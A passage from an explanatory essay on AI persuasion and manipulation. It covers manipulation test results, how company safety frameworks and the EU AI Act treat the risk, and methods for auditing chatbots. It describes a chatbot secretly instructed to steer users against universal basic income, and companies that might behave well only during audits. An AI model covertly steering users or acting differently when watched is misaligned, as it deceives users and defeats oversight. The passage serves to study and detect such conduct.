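In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of replies from the other version. But on most measures, the two versions did not clearly differ in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, but this doesn't show that they reduced it.

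A developer that counted only manipulative phrases could therefore conclude that a persuasive model was safe. This fits the evidence that AI persuades people mainly with information, since a one-sided list of facts may contain none of the eight tactics. Results also varied by subject and country. Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the cards worked unusually well.

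Most of the outcomes were preferences or decisions, such as which supplement to choose, rather than beliefs in specific false claims. The evaluation is therefore a better test of whether a model can steer people than of whether it leaves them misinformed.

### What companies and EU law cover

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and how it will respond. It included results from the manipulation tests in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would address the problem through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no separate threshold for persuasion in its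 2025 versions, but the company's usage rules prohibit using Claude to create misinformation.

These frameworks concentrate on severe harm. A chatbot that often gives people slightly wrong health advice would probably not trigger any of them.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, as well as systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the prohibition applies only when the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm".

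A chatbot that cites invented studies to persuade cancer patients to buy ginger instead of having chemotherapy would probably break this rule. An ordinary assistant that mistakenly said ginger could replace chemotherapy probably would not, because an honest error isn't a manipulative technique. The rule also seems to leave out false beliefs that don't affect any harmful decision. The rule would be hard to apply to a chatbot that slightly shifted millions of people's opinions on universal basic income, because nobody could easily show who had suffered significant harm.

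The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by listing harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess a risk related to the one it removed from its own framework.

### Detecting a hidden agenda from outside

Rules against secret steering have little effect if nobody can detect it. An outside auditor can ask a chatbot the same questions many times and look for a consistent slant. But auditors often query the underlying model through code, which leaves out the instructions, search tools and memory that a company adds to its product.

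*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes a more realistic method. Just before the 2026 midterms, 160 people let a browser extension put political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The extension asked each question twice with personalisation on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated each answer's political slant without being told which answers were personalised.

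Personalised answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 SD more than non-personalised answers did. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, and the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers asked each question twice in each setting to account for the normal variation in ChatGPT's answers.

An auditor could adapt the method CITP used to test personalisation to look for secret instructions to steer people. They could compare a company's chatbot with the same model under neutral instructions, on topics where someone might have a motive to steer. The choice of topics matters because steering can be rare. The chatbot with the hidden agenda on UBI raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who held 50 random conversations with it would have had about an 18% chance of never seeing UBI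 mentioned (0.966^50). Questions about jobs and taxes would have exposed the agenda much faster.

Using real users' accounts also makes it harder for a company to recognise the auditor and behave well only during the test. Still, a slant may not be deliberate, since it could come from the training data or from personalisation. To find out, an auditor would need to see the system prompt, and also the training records if the company might have trained the slant into the model.

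### Who decides what is true?

The main objection to rules against misleading AI is that someone has to decide what counts as misleading. A government could use this power to suppress criticism, and honest experts can be wrong. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped that May, as the question became more openly disputed. If a few chatbots answer most people's questions, a similar mistake could be much harder to escape.

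Companies could also let the models decide. DiGiuseppe and Robison told GPT-4.1 to argue for the consensus among economists, but let the model determine what that consensus was. That seems reasonable in a short experiment on well-studied topics, but it would give a lot of power to a model that millions of people consult.

One reply is that regulators can set many rules about how a chatbot persuades people without deciding what is true. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A regulator can prohibit a company from secretly instructing its chatbot to argue against universal basic income without knowing whether the policy is a good idea. Similarly, people can establish that a chatbot cited a nonexistent study without settling where COVID-19 came from.

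Another reply is that courts already judge truth in limited areas, such as whether a seller lied about a product or an advertisement made a false medical claim. The accused can present evidence and appeal. Extending such rules to chatbots wouldn't require a general authority on truth. Without such rules, companies still decide what their chatbots present as true, with less scrutiny and usually no appeal.

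These replies work well against invented evidence and secret instructions, but less well against selective emphasis. Deciding that an answer about immigration left out something important requires a view on what a fair answer would include, and people who disagree about immigration will often disagree about that too. Auditors can partly avoid this problem by comparing a chatbot's answers to different users, or its answers with and without an instruction. They can then show that something changed the answer without judging which version was fair.
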